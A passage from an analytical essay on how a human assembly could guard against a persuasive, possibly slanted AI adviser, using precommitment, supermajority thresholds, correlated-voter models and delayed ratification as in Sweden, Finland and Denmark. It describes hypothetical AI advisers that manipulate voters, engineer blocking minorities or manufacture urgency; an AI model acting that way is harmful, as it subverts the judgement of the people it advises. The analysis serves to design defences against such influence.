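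Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, showed that the best rule sometimes requires people to waste money even when there are only two possible levels of need, correcting Amador and colleagues' conclusion that it never does. A slow and expensive procedure for amending a binding imposes this kind of waste. It might be justified if it deters people who have been talked into a change more than it deters people with good reasons for one, though this does not follow from the model.

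### When committing in advance gains nothing

Work in game theory seems to count against binding even when the speaker is known to have an agenda. In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) consider a listener who can announce beforehand what evidence will persuade him. In one example, five facts are arranged in a row, each equally likely to support the speaker's position or not. The listener wants to agree only if at least three support it, but the speaker has time to present just two. The listener makes a mistake in 10 of the 32 equally likely cases if he accepts any two supporting facts, but in 5 if he requires the two to be next to each other.

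The listener doesn't need to bind himself to this stricter rule. The speaker can present a neighbouring pair in 19 of the 32 cases, and the listener ought to agree in 15 of those, so he still wants to follow the rule after seeing such a pair. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the same is true of every optimal rule in their model.

In *Evidence Games*, Hart, Kremer and Perry (2016) prove a related theorem for a listener who chooses a reward. In their example, a dean wants to pay professors what they are worth. Half of the professors have no evidence about their worth, which averages 60. A quarter have good news, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90. The other quarter have bad news and are worth 30. Those with bad news keep quiet, so the dean pays everyone who presents no evidence 50, the average worth of that group.

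The dean would gain nothing by promising salaries in advance. To get professors to reveal bad news, he would have to pay more for bad news than for silence, and would then overpay the least valuable professors and underpay more valuable ones. The theorem extends this result to all cases that meet the conditions in the table.

| Condition | Does an AI adviser meet it? |
|---|---|
| The speaker can hide evidence but cannot fake it | Only where people check its claims, which they cannot do for many moral arguments |
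| The speaker wants the same result whatever the evidence shows | Yes if it has a fixed slant, no if it is trying to help people find the right answer |
| The speaker reveals everything if hiding gains nothing, and the listener takes unexpected disclosures at face value | Possibly, depending on its training |
| The listener chooses on a continuous scale and prefers to be closer to the ideal response | Not when the assembly votes yes or no |
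| The listener draws the right conclusions from what the speaker presents and leaves out | Not if persuasion works |

Yes-or-no decisions cause problems even if the other conditions hold. Jiang (2020), in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*, gives the example of a regulator who approves an aircraft design only if she is more than two-thirds sure that it is good. If manufacturers disclosed all their bad test results, she would be sure enough to approve a design when they disclosed nothing. But then they would have a reason to hide bad results, and their silence would no longer reassure her enough to approve. The stable, mostly truthful behaviour on which Hart and colleagues rely therefore does not exist in this case.

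The last condition in the table, that listeners will respond correctly to what they hear, matters most for the assembly. Good's theorem rests on the same assumption. The members want a binding because they doubt this assumption, so they cannot conclude from the theorem that a binding would be useless. They could still draw a practical lesson from it, which is that they would have less need to bind themselves if somebody checked the adviser's evidence and members learned to ask what the adviser had left out.

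Committing in advance can also help for reasons that the theorem leaves out. Osun and Ozbay (2021), in a paper also called *Evidence Games*, tested a simple game of this kind in the laboratory and found that commitment improved the outcome. They suggest that some people dislike lying enough to reveal unfavourable evidence even when it costs them money, and that a listener can take advantage of this by setting the rewards beforehand. An AI adviser might behave similarly if its developers had trained it to be honest. Relying on a speaker's limitations is riskier. Glazer and Rubinstein's *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* lets the speaker lie about himself but assumes that he has only a limited ability to work out which lie will succeed, and a very capable AI would probably find one that does.

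### Whether binding is dogmatism

Someone could object that binding is just elaborate closed-mindedness. Saul Kripke raised a paradox in the early 1970s that makes this worry precise. If a person knows that something is true, any evidence against it must be misleading, and it is reasonable to ignore misleading evidence. So anyone who knows something should apparently resolve now to ignore all future evidence against it, however strong it looks. That conclusion is absurd, but it is not obvious which step is wrong. Gilbert Harman's answer is that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Someone who hears strong evidence against her belief may no longer know that it is true, and she then loses her reason for ignoring the evidence.

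An assembly that refused to hear the case for the programme because it "knew" the programme was wrong would be making this mistake. Binding only its actions is different because the members can still listen and be convinced. They can have reason to bind their actions without knowing that the programme is wrong, as long as they know that being convinced by this adviser is a poor sign that it is right (60% in the example, when they need 75%). Harman's answer does not undermine that reason. The members expected the arguments to be convincing, so finding them convincing is no evidence that the adviser is more reliable than they had thought.

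The choice of g can still be dogmatic. If the members set g low merely because the programme seems arrogant to them today, they are again justifying the binding with the disputed view, and a low enough g will always favour a total ban. It would be better to base g on how often people who changed their minds after a comparable process turned out to be right, although somebody would still have to judge who was right. A total ban that nobody could ever lift would also be dogmatic in practice, because nothing the members learned about wild animals would affect the animals, even if it changed the members' minds.

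People should not bind themselves against every change of mind they expect. Briggs discusses a scientist who thinks she has strong evidence for a hypothesis but knows that most scientists in her position justifiably come to doubt their discoveries within three months. If she expects to respond rationally to sound evidence, she should lower her confidence now. By the same reasoning, members who expect honest argument to win them over should already be less sure that the programme is wrong. Only the part of the change that they attribute to persuasion rather than honest argument gives them a reason to bind.

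### How well people choose their own bindings

All of this assumes that people can estimate how badly they will judge later. The best evidence on whether they can comes from savings. Many people want to be bound, and *When Commitment Fails*, by the economist Anett John, notes that people in developing countries have long used savings clubs and travelling deposit collectors to commit themselves to saving. In the Philippines, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered bank clients an account that locked their money until they reached a date or savings goal of their own choosing. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006) reports that 28% accepted, and that a year later savings had grown much more among clients who were offered the account than among those who were not.

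John's own experiment, also in the Philippines, had a less encouraging result. Clients committed to regular deposits and chose the penalty they would pay if they stopped. Savings rose on average, but 55% of the clients who signed up defaulted and paid the penalty. Many of them had probably underestimated their weakness and picked penalties too small to keep them saving, so they would have been better off with a stronger commitment or none.

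An assembly could easily make the same mistake, since its members draft the binding before they have experienced how persuasive the adviser is. A requirement of 60% of the votes, for example, might seem demanding at the first session, but it would not stop 150 of 200 members. The savers found out within months that their penalties were too small and could choose a different contract next time, but the members might not find out that their binding was too weak until after the programme had begun.

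## Supermajorities when one adviser speaks to every voter

The members could not have known at the first session how high a threshold they would need. People usually set a high threshold because many voters seldom make the same mistake at once. That assumes the voters err for separate reasons, which is much less likely if they have all spent a year talking to the same adviser.

### How a threshold filters independent errors

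The mathematics goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, give the example of 100,000 voters who are each right only 51% of the time, whose majority is right with a probability of about 0.99999999987.

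The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why. Independent votes behave like tosses of a biased coin, and over many tosses the share of heads settles near the coin's bias. The same reasoning works for any threshold. A large group will almost always pass a change if each voter's chance of backing it is above the threshold, and almost always reject it if the chance is below.

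A supermajority threshold can therefore protect a group whose members lean slightly the wrong way. Suppose 1,001 people vote independently on a bad change, and each has a 55% chance of backing it. The average number of votes in favor is 551, with a standard deviation of about 16. Under simple majority rule the change passes more than 999 times in 1,000, because Condorcet's theorem works in reverse when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. A two-thirds rule requires 668 votes, which is more than seven standard deviations above the average, and the chance of getting them is below one in a trillion.

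The same rule would block a good change that each voter had a 60% chance of backing. A threshold separates good changes from bad ones only if good changes attract more support and the threshold lies between the two levels of support.

### What happens when the adviser reaches everyone

Now suppose that all 1,001 people consult one AI adviser, which favours the bad change, and that it persuades a third of those who would have voted against the change. Each voter's chance of backing the change rises from 55% to 70%, and the change wins a two-thirds majority about 99 times in 100. The table gives the chance of passage at different levels of support.

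| Each voter's chance of backing the change | Two-thirds rule | Three-quarters rule | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 60% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 65% | 13% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 99% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 75% | over 99.9% | 51% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 51% |

Each rule protects almost completely until each voter's chance of voting yes reaches a certain point, and hardly at all beyond it. The shift is abrupt, especially in a large electorate. With a million voters, a rise of about a fifth of a percentage point in that chance could turn near-certain rejection into near-certain passage.

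Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI persuaded 48% of opponents to switch sides. If an adviser had the same effect on an electorate in which 45% oppose a change, support would rise by 21.6 points, from 55% to about 77%. That would meet a two-thirds or three-quarters threshold, but not a four-fifths one.

This calculation assumes that people vote straight after the conversation, although most of the average effect had faded when the researchers asked again months later. It also attributes every switch to the adviser, although some opponents would probably have changed their answer after chatting about something else, and it assumes that no supporters turn against the change. The three-quarters result depends on these assumptions, since support would fall just short if 4 of the 48 percentage points came from people who would have switched anyway. The two-thirds result depends less on them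 because it requires a conversion rate of only 26%, which is within the range that the human persuaders achieved.

The initial split of opinion also matters. If 190 of the assembly's 200 members opposed the programme at first and 48% of them changed their minds, 101 members would support it, which is a bare majority and far from two thirds. Even a moderate threshold would therefore protect the assembly against an effect of this size. But a year with the adviser could well change more minds than one conversation.

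### Why more voters stop helping

Votes can depend on each other even if voters never meet. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that, in late 2007, asks a group of economists whether a recession is coming and prevents them from communicating with each other. If the public data wrongly suggest that banks are healthy, or if the economists all interpret the data with the same faulty theory, most of them will be wrong. Asking more economists trained in the same way doesn't correct either error.

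In the early 1990s, the political scientist Krishna Ladha showed that shared information usually makes votes correlated, and that majorities do better when the correlation is weaker, because one voter's correct judgement is then more likely to offset another's error. One of his theorems covers interchangeable voters, meaning that swapping any of them leaves the probability of each combination of votes the same. This suits an assembly in which the designers of the voting rule cannot tell beforehand who will judge well.

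Dietrich and Spiekermann assume that votes are independent once the causes voters share are held fixed. They also assume that circumstances are at least as likely to favour correct judgement by any given amount as to favour error by the same amount. Under their theorem, larger groups are still more reliable, but reliability levels off as the group grows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the ceiling is the probability that the shared circumstances point towards the truth, plus half the probability that they point neither way.

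In a simple model, even a weak correlation between votes is enough to defeat a supermajority threshold. Each of the 1,001 voters copies the adviser with a probability of one third, and otherwise backs the bad change with a probability of 55%. The adviser is equally likely to favour or oppose the change. Average support is then 53%, and the correlation between any two votes is only about 0.11, so the voters would not look like a bloc. If they voted independently, a change with 53% support would practically never reach two thirds. In this model it does so about half the time, whenever the adviser favours it. An adviser that favoured only one bad change in 20 would still get that one passed, however many people voted.

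*Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) shows that a suitable voting rule still leads a very large group of correlated voters to the right answer if the average covariance between voters, a measure of how far their votes move together, becomes small as the population grows. This condition might hold if people mostly influence their neighbours, since each voter's neighbours become a smaller share of the population as it grows. It fails when everybody listens to one adviser, because each additional voter is as closely tied to all the others as the first ones were.

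### How high the best threshold is

If votes were independent, the assembly would hardly need a supermajority. *Special Majorities Rationalized* (Goodin and List, 2003) treats a threshold as a standard of proof, like the one a criminal jury applies. In its version of Condorcet's model, both options are equally likely at the outset to be right, and confidence in the result depends on the margin in votes. If each voter has a 55% chance of being right, a margin of m votes in favour makes the odds (0.55/0.45)^m to 1 that the change is good. The wildlife programme requires more than 75% confidence, so a margin of seven votes out of 1,001 would be enough. For 95% confidence, 15 votes would do. People have reason to demand hundreds of extra votes only if they doubt that the votes are independent or that the voters are competent.

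The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock measured the best threshold differently. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, a person chooses a voting rule before knowing which decisions will come up. The best threshold minimises the sum of two expected costs. The first is the harm that others' decisions do to her, which falls as the rule requires more people to agree and reaches zero at unanimity, when she can veto anything. The second is the cost of reaching agreement, which rises slowly at first and then steeply near unanimity, because each holdout can demand a lot in return for consent. The best threshold is close to unanimity for decisions that could take away established rights, and lower for most ordinary public business.

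Buchanan and Tullock argue that the harm a member can expect from group decisions falls to zero when decisions must be unanimous. This holds only if people refuse what would harm them. A member whom an adviser has persuaded will consent to the harm, so unanimity no longer rules it out. If the adviser could persuade practically everyone, raising the threshold would make bargaining harder and give almost no protection. A high threshold is worth the added difficulty when persuasion works on many members but leaves a sizeable minority unmoved.

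Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, give a more precise number, 64%. When people disagree along a single dimension, such as how much to spend, the median voter's preferred option can beat every other in a majority vote. With several dimensions there may be no such option, and majorities can replace A with B, B with C and C with A. Caplin and Nalebuff give conditions under which no alternative can get 64% of the votes against the option that the average voter likes best. The figure is 1 − 1/e, about 63.2%, rounded up. The main condition is that people's views thin out smoothly away from one centre instead of splitting into opposed camps.

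The 64% rule is valuable because it prevents endless reversals, but it does so whether or not the average voter is right. If an adviser shifts everyone's views by the same amount, the average shifts with them, and the rule then protects the new position as firmly as it would have the old one. If the adviser instead splits the group into camps, the condition fails and the rule is no longer guaranteed to prevent endless reversals.

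Very high thresholds can also change how people vote. According to *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (2014), research on voters with different information has found that majority rule uses that information efficiently in large groups, while unanimity always leads to some mistaken decisions. Under unanimity, a vote matters only if everyone else is in favour, so a doubtful voter may reason that the others must know something and vote yes against her own judgement. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, prove a related result for groups whose members want the same thing but differ in ability. Under a supermajority rule, it is rational for all of them to vote on their own information only if the threshold is the best one available. In the assembly, the doubtful voter's inference would also be unsound, because the members she deferred to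 would have got much of their confidence from the adviser she was unsure about.

### Keeping the voters' errors apart

Instead of raising the threshold, voters could make their votes more independent. An assembly could divide into chambers, or a country into regions, each with a different adviser, and require a majority in every one. Suppose there are three chambers, and each adviser has a 10% chance of a slant strong enough to get a bad change approved. All three chambers would approve the change in 1 in 1,000 cases if the slants are unrelated, but in 1 in 10 if the slants come from training data or methods that the advisers share. Even if the overlap is only partial, a 5% chance that a common slant affects every adviser keeps the risk at 5% or more, however many chambers there are.

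Buying advisers from different companies would help to the extent that the companies' models differ. Hackenburg and colleagues used six models from four developers and told them all to argue for a given position, so their results don't show whether the models would lean the same way without such instructions. They point out that developers could tilt public contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Two companies with the same commercial or political aim could produce the same tilt even with quite different models.

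Regional requirements can be weak even without AI. Schwartzberg's *Counting the Many* describes British Columbia's 2005 referendum on a new voting system, which needed 60% of the provincial vote and a majority in 60% of the districts. The proposal missed the first requirement, with 57.7% of the vote, but met the second easily, with a majority in 77 of the 79 districts. Because the districts voted alike, the regional requirement added no further obstacle.

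A randomly chosen control group that reflected without AI advice would reveal more about the adviser's effect. If 200 of the 1,001 voters were in this group and 55% of them backed the change, compared with 70% of the others, the 15-point gap would be too large to attribute to chance, because its margin of error would be about 8 points. In an assembly of 200 with a control group of 40, the margin would be about 17 points, so the same gap could be due to chance.

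As in the experiments, the gap between the groups would reflect both persuasion and learning, so it could not settle which group was right. It could still trigger a further requirement, such as two-thirds support in the unadvised group as well. Advised members would then have to make the case in their own words. Persuasion might still help a change meet this requirement. If advised members were as persuasive as the human persuaders, who won over 24 to 34% of opponents, support in the unadvised group would rise from 55% to between 66 and 70%, which is roughly the two-thirds threshold.

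The comparison also depends on how well the two groups are separated. Unadvised members would hear the adviser's arguments from colleagues, read articles written with AI, and consult experts who used it. If those AI systems shared the adviser's training, both groups' views would shift in the same direction. The gap between them would shrink, and the members might take this as evidence that the adviser had little influence.

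Secret ballots stop members from following a respected colleague's vote, and stop anyone from rewarding or punishing them for their own. But they don't remove the adviser's influence, which comes before the vote. Isolating members from one another wouldn't remove it either, and would leave them less informed because they couldn't pool what they know. Both measures help least when members' private sources of information all depend on the same model, or on several models with the same slant.

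### Who holds the veto

Every supermajority rule favours the status quo. Schwartzberg, a political theorist, objects that this gives some citizens' judgements more weight than others' and gives a veto to a minority that may be powerful rather than vulnerable. US senators used the filibuster, which takes three fifths of the Senate to end, to obstruct civil rights laws. The Equal Rights Amendment failed in 1982, three states short of the 38 it needed, though seven more votes across three state senates would have been enough to ratify it.

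The British Columbia proposal is closer to the wildlife case. It came from an assembly of 160 citizens, chosen almost at random, who had spent months learning about electoral systems. The 60% rule blocked their recommendation, and the vote result cannot show whether the rule blocked a mistake or something they had learned.

High thresholds can also hurt the smallest groups they are supposed to protect. Suppose the 200 members form camps of 75, 75 and 50. Under majority rule any two camps can pass a proposal, so each has something to bargain with. Under a three-quarters rule the only pair that can pass one is the two larger camps, so the smallest loses its bargaining power. At four fifths all three must agree, so the smallest camp can veto new proposals but cannot change an existing rule that the others like. Kwiek (2012), in *Repeated Voting with Complete Information*, finds a similar shift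 of power when a committee keeps voting until one side reaches the threshold and delay is costly. Under simple majority the median voter decides, while under a supermajority rule more extreme voters do.

An adviser can exploit the veto as well. Suppose 180 of the 200 members rightly want to relieve some suffering in the wild, and the adviser wants nothing done. Under majority rule, it would have to turn 80 of the 180 against the proposal. Under a four-fifths rule, it would have to turn only 21 of the 180, or about 12%, which is far below the conversion rate that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. The higher threshold makes it harder for an adviser to get a proposal passed but much easier to get one blocked, so it is a poor defence for a group that doesn't know which outcome its adviser wants.

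Defenders reply that a bias towards the status quo can be fair. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* notes that these rules treat all voters alike and discriminate only between outcomes. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* (2008) grants that neutrality between options is hard to dispute in elections, but suggests that people might reasonably want constitutional change only with overwhelming support. Criminal trials are similarly biased towards acquittal because most people think it is worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. The camps' bargaining also protects a losing minority only if that minority can later find new allies and reverse the decision, which it could not do after someone had re-engineered the animals.

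Goodin and List suggest removing the bias by requiring the same supermajority for either option. The assembly would need four fifths to approve the programme and four fifths to rule it out, and otherwise the matter would stay undecided. They prove that no voting rule can give minorities a veto, treat both options alike and avoid deadlocks in which one side has more votes but nothing is decided. Accepting deadlock is sensible when a tolerable third option exists. Their example is a mild drug that the state neither approves nor bans but lets shops sell as a folk remedy. For the animals, however, deadlock would be the same as rejection, since predators would go on killing.

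Schwartzberg accepts a bias where there are good moral grounds for it, as in jury trials, and she told the CMC Forum in an interview that she was sure supermajority rules had blocked some amendments she would have regretted. She would still rather protect constitutions with slower procedures, such as two majority votes at different times. The legal scholar Eric Posner replies in his review, *Melissa Schwartzberg’s Counting the Many*, that this also favours the status quo. He adds that clubs, companies and charities use supermajority rules almost everywhere, though people join them voluntarily. He is right that both methods make change harder, but they block different changes. A four-fifths rule blocks a change that 70% of people support steadily for decades, while two majority votes would let it through and stop only a change that loses its majority between the votes.

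## Delay and repeated ratification

Whether a second vote blocks a decision depends on what happens during the wait. A one-off influence may wear off. Opponents get time to check and answer the claims that won people over, and people who were absent the first time may get a vote. If the assembly had to approve the wildlife programme once now and once more in five years, its members might hope for all of these effects, but the wait would not guarantee any of them.

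### Two parliaments with an election between them

Sweden, Finland and Denmark all require two parliaments to approve a constitutional amendment. Sweden's *The Instrument of Government* (2024) requires a proposal to reach the chamber of the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, at least nine months before an election, unless five sixths of the Riksdag's constitutional committee agree to a shorter time. If the Riksdag votes yes, the proposal stays pending until after the election. A tenth of the members then have fifteen days to call for a referendum, which takes place on election day if a third of the members support the idea. The referendum can only reject the proposal, and to do so the votes against must form a majority and exceed half of the valid votes in the election. Unless a referendum rejects the proposal, the newly elected Riksdag votes again on the same wording.

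The procedure is meant to give time to reflect and think through the consequences, according to the Riksdag's *Constitutional amendments pending decision*. In November 2026, the Riksdag used it to make future amendments harder. The new thresholds apply from 1 April 2027 (Riksdag, *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende*, 2026).

| Country | First vote | After the election | Referendum |
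|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, until 31 March 2027 | Majority of those voting | Majority of those voting | Only if a third of members want one |
| Sweden, from 1 April 2027 | At least half of all members | Two thirds of all members | Only if a third of members want one |
| Finland | Majority of those voting | Two thirds of those voting | None required |
| Denmark | Majority of those voting | Majority of those voting | Always; needs a majority that is also at least 40% of the electorate |

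None of these rules fixes the length of the wait. In Denmark, the government has to call an election once parliament has passed the bill, so the second vote could follow within months. In Sweden, the nine months run from the day the proposal reaches the chamber, and the first vote can come much later. The Riksdag's *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026) reports that parliament first approved a right to abortion on 20 May 2026 and confirmed it on 11 November, less than six months later. The stricter amendment rules took thirteen months, and a proposal passed just after an election could wait almost four years.

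The election is also an imprecise way to consult new people. Seven packages of amendments were pending when Swedes voted in 2026, and voters were also choosing between parties on every other issue. The abortion package also made it possible to revoke some dual nationals' citizenship and to restrict associations involved in serious crime. Since the second vote had to be on identical wording, the new parliament could not accept one part and reject another. A referendum would have put a single package to the voters, but members who wanted a referendum on the stricter amendment rules got 70 votes in the Riksdag and needed 117.

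Still, a delay can show that a consensus doesn't last. *Political Consensus in the Balance* (Ruotsi, 2025) describes how the stricter rules began with cross-party agreement but later divided the governing parties. The Sweden Democrats opposed them in the final vote, while five other parties supplied 243 votes in favour, more than the 233 that the new two-thirds rule would have required.

An equivalent rule for the assembly would have a newly drawn group of citizens take the second vote. This would help if the adviser had influenced only the first group, but it would achieve little if the whole country had been consulting the adviser, because the new members would already hold many of the same views.

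### How long AI persuasion lasts

The longest follow-up so far comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who in September 2026 contacted people whom AI or human persuaders had tried to sway on British policy. Of these, 2,782 rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations (median ten). The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, the researchers gave people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later and could no longer detect any effect on donations. They had not preregistered the follow-up, but the decline is so large that this hardly matters.

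Shorter follow-ups have given very different results. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that when an AI argued people out of a conspiracy theory, the effect had not faded after two months. The change in moral judgements in Hong Kong had not faded after two weeks either. When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating was 4.4 straight afterwards and 4.7 at the follow-up. When it argued for leniency, the rating went from 7.1 to 7.0.

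Teng and colleagues describe the Hong Kong effect as growing stronger, but neither of these later changes was statistically significant, and only 47 people came back. The participants may also have remembered their earlier answers, since they were rating the same one-sentence scenarios. The result is still a warning against very short delays. Teng and colleagues cite earlier research in which the effect of pressure from other people disappeared within about three days.

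The ten-month result can be turned into a rough rate of decay. If the effect shrinks by the same proportion every month, its half-life is

10 × ln 2 ÷ ln(12.9 ÷ 1.9) ≈ 3.6 months.

The confidence interval for the later figure corresponds to half-lives of 2.0 to 5.1 months. On the central estimate, a third of a one-off influence would have remained after the wait for Sweden's abortion amendment, and about 8% after the wait for the stricter amendment rules.

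However, this assumes the shape of the curve, which two measurements cannot establish. A half-life of 3.6 months would leave about 83% of the effect after one month, twice what *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* measured. The one-month result would imply a half-life of about three weeks, which would leave almost nothing after ten months. The studies used different models and issues, so their results may not lie on one curve. If they do, the effect probably drops quickly at first and then much more slowly, and some of it may never go away.

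The next table compares two curves that fit the one-month result. One halves steadily, while in the other 1.9 points are permanent and the rest fades within a few months.

| Months since the conversation | Effect left with steady halving (points) | Effect left with a permanent remainder (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| 1 | 10.7 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
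| 60 | under 0.1 | 1.9 |

If the first curve is right, waiting longer keeps helping for a year or more, but if the second is right, waiting three months helps nearly as much as waiting five years. Following up with the same people at several dates would show which curve is closer, and would be cheap compared with the original experiments.

Suppose that 10 of the assembly's 200 members supported the programme from the start and the adviser won over another 140. For a majority at the second vote, 91 of those 140, or 65%, would have to stay persuaded. If they fell away in proportion to the ten-month decline, only about 20 would remain, and the programme would get around 30 votes. This estimate probably overstates the effect of the delay, since a year of conversations is likely to have a more lasting effect than 14 minutes. An average shift on a scale also does not translate neatly into numbers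 of converts.

### Whether good arguments outlast bad ones

A view that fades may still have been right, because people forget true things too. Members who voted for the programme because they had learned how most young animals die might stop thinking about those deaths.

There is some evidence that well-supported changes of mind last longer than badly supported ones. Arguing people out of conspiracy theories mostly involves giving them accurate information, and the resulting drop in belief lasted. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a reflective conversation with an AI made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. Among 400 participants, the improvement was as large 14 days later as it was immediately after the conversation.

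The Hong Kong results suggest otherwise. The direction in which the chatbot pushed was unrelated to which view was better supported, yet both shifts lasted. These studies also differ in subject, length and method, and none compared good and bad arguments for the same conclusion over time. Until someone does, it would be unwise to treat a view's persistence as proof that it came from moral learning.

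Rebuttals could help separate sound arguments from unsound ones, which time alone does not do. A listener cannot check dozens of claims during a short conversation, but other people could do so over several months. The Swedish requirement of identical wording helps because it gives critics a fixed text to answer. Rebuttal works less well for moral arguments, where there may be no fact to check. Members would also have to come across the rebuttals without the adviser's answer attached.

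### If people keep consulting the adviser

In all these follow-ups, the persuasive conversations stopped. During a real wait, people would presumably keep asking the adviser about the question they had to vote on again. If each conversation restored the original 12.9 points, a member who had one the day before the second vote would be as strongly influenced as at the first, whether six months or five years had passed. The delay would then postpone both good and bad changes without filtering out either.

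| Arrangement | Effect at the second vote (points) |
|---|---|
| Five-year wait, advice until the day before | 12.9 |
| Five-year wait, no advice in the last ten months | 1.9 |
| Ten-month wait with no advice | 1.9 |

On these assumptions, a longer wait makes a difference only if it includes a longer break from advice. The assumptions may understate the effect of repeated advice. Hackenburg and colleagues left for future work the question of whether repeated conversations sustain an effect or add to it. Most experiments have measured only a single conversation, according to *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset in which people discussed one topic with an AI in each of four weeks. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants found a chatbot more competent and useful with each session, felt closer to it and told it more about themselves. An adviser that knew its listeners better and was more trusted by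 them might well become more persuasive, though the experiment did not establish that closeness caused people to disclose more.

It can be hard to tell whether an effect has lasted or been renewed. In the medical experiment reported in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients had access to a chatbot that stopped working right after their visit to the doctor. Three to six months later, there were still signs of an effect on the tests they received, but not on their prescriptions. The paper describes this evidence as suggestive, and the experiment could not determine whether one exposure had changed what patients asked for or whether they had kept consulting other AI tools.

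A break would be hard to enforce for the same reason. *Tailored to you* cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults reported using AI every day. An assembly could suspend its own adviser fairly easily, but it could hardly stop members from asking another model at home or reading what others had written with one. Banning only conversations about the pending question would be more realistic, but even that would depend largely on members' honesty.

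The break might also leave members worse at judging. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people who repeatedly judged true and false information with an AI's help for four weeks. They did much better with the AI, but their accuracy on new items without it fell steadily. Members who had relied on an adviser for a year could have the same difficulty weighing the case alone. They would need time to practise before the second vote, perhaps in discussions with people who had never used the adviser.

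One partial solution is to assign the break at random. If support fell among the members who stopped consulting the adviser but held steady among those who continued, the advice was sustaining that support. The members would then know that their agreement depended on hearing the case repeatedly, but they would still have to work out whether the adviser had been renewing its persuasion or reminding them of good reasons.

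### Waiting for guns and for refunds

Governments impose shorter waits on other decisions. The best evidence on their effects comes from American laws that make people wait before collecting a handgun. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths*, compared states as they introduced and dropped waiting periods from 1970 onwards. They estimated that the waits cut gun homicides by about 17% and gun suicides by 7 to 11%. Edwards, Nesson and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun*, found a smaller drop in gun suicides, of 2 to 5%, and no clear effect on homicides. The evidence is therefore stronger for suicide, which fits the idea that a wait works best against a passing impulse.

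That is also why the figures do not apply to the assembly. Many people's despair or rage eases within a few days, and usually nobody is trying to keep it going. The members have held their new view of predators for months, and they have reasons for it. Waiting periods are still a relevant example for the assembly because they can prevent serious harm without anyone having to judge whose motives are bad. Every buyer waits the same time.

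Cooling-off periods for sales are less encouraging. American buyers have three business days to cancel many purchases made at their door, and buyers in the European Union generally have 14 days for doorstep and online purchases. The legal scholar Jeff Sovern surveyed American sellers and found that few buyers cancelled. Some were no doubt happy with their purchases, but a buyer still under the influence of a sales pitch has no reason to cancel, and one with doubts still has to take the step of cancelling.

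Under delayed ratification, a pending amendment lapses unless a majority votes for it again, whereas a sale stands unless the buyer cancels it. The assembly should keep the requirement for another vote. If the programme went ahead automatically after five years unless members objected, apathy would help it proceed.

### What waiting costs

Some decisions cannot wait for an election, so Finland's constitution lets parliament amend it without one if five sixths of those voting declare the amendment urgent and two thirds then approve it. Parliament did this in 2018 to allow for new intelligence laws. Sweden has chosen to speed up emergency decisions but not amendments. *KU säger ja till grundlagsändring om stärkt konstitutionell beredskap* (Riksdag, 2026) describes changes that will let a qualified majority in parliament give the government special powers to issue rules in a serious peacetime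 crisis. Parliament can take these powers back at any time. *Ja till ändring av grundlagen* (Johansson, 2026) reports criticism that the changes could make future abuse of power easier.

An exception for urgent cases is dangerous with a persuasive adviser, because the adviser could also persuade people that a case is urgent. Even a five-sixths threshold gives much less protection if the voters have all heard the same alarming forecast. The Swedish arrangement is safer in one respect, since parliament can withdraw the powers. An assembly could similarly allow quick action that it can reverse, such as treating a disease in one population of animals, and require the full wait before re-engineering a species.

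Good changes have to wait as long as bad ones. In the earlier numerical example, the adviser's influence produced an expected benefit of 0.45 from good changes and an expected harm of 0.90 from bad ones. If a good programme would bring its benefits evenly over 100 years, a five-year wait would lose 5% of them, leaving about 0.43. The wait is then better than a permanent ban if it lets through fewer than 47% of the bad changes that would otherwise have passed. If the benefits were available for only ten years, the wait would lose half of them and would have to stop more than three quarters of the bad changes. Both thresholds assume that every good change survives the second vote. Animals that are suffering now and die during the wait gain nothing from a later approval.

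Requiring two votes also gives opponents two chances. An adviser aiming to prevent any action on wild animals would only need to turn a majority against the programme at one of the votes. That is harder than blocking the programme under a four-fifths rule, but the procedure still favours the status quo.

### Waldron's case for delay alone

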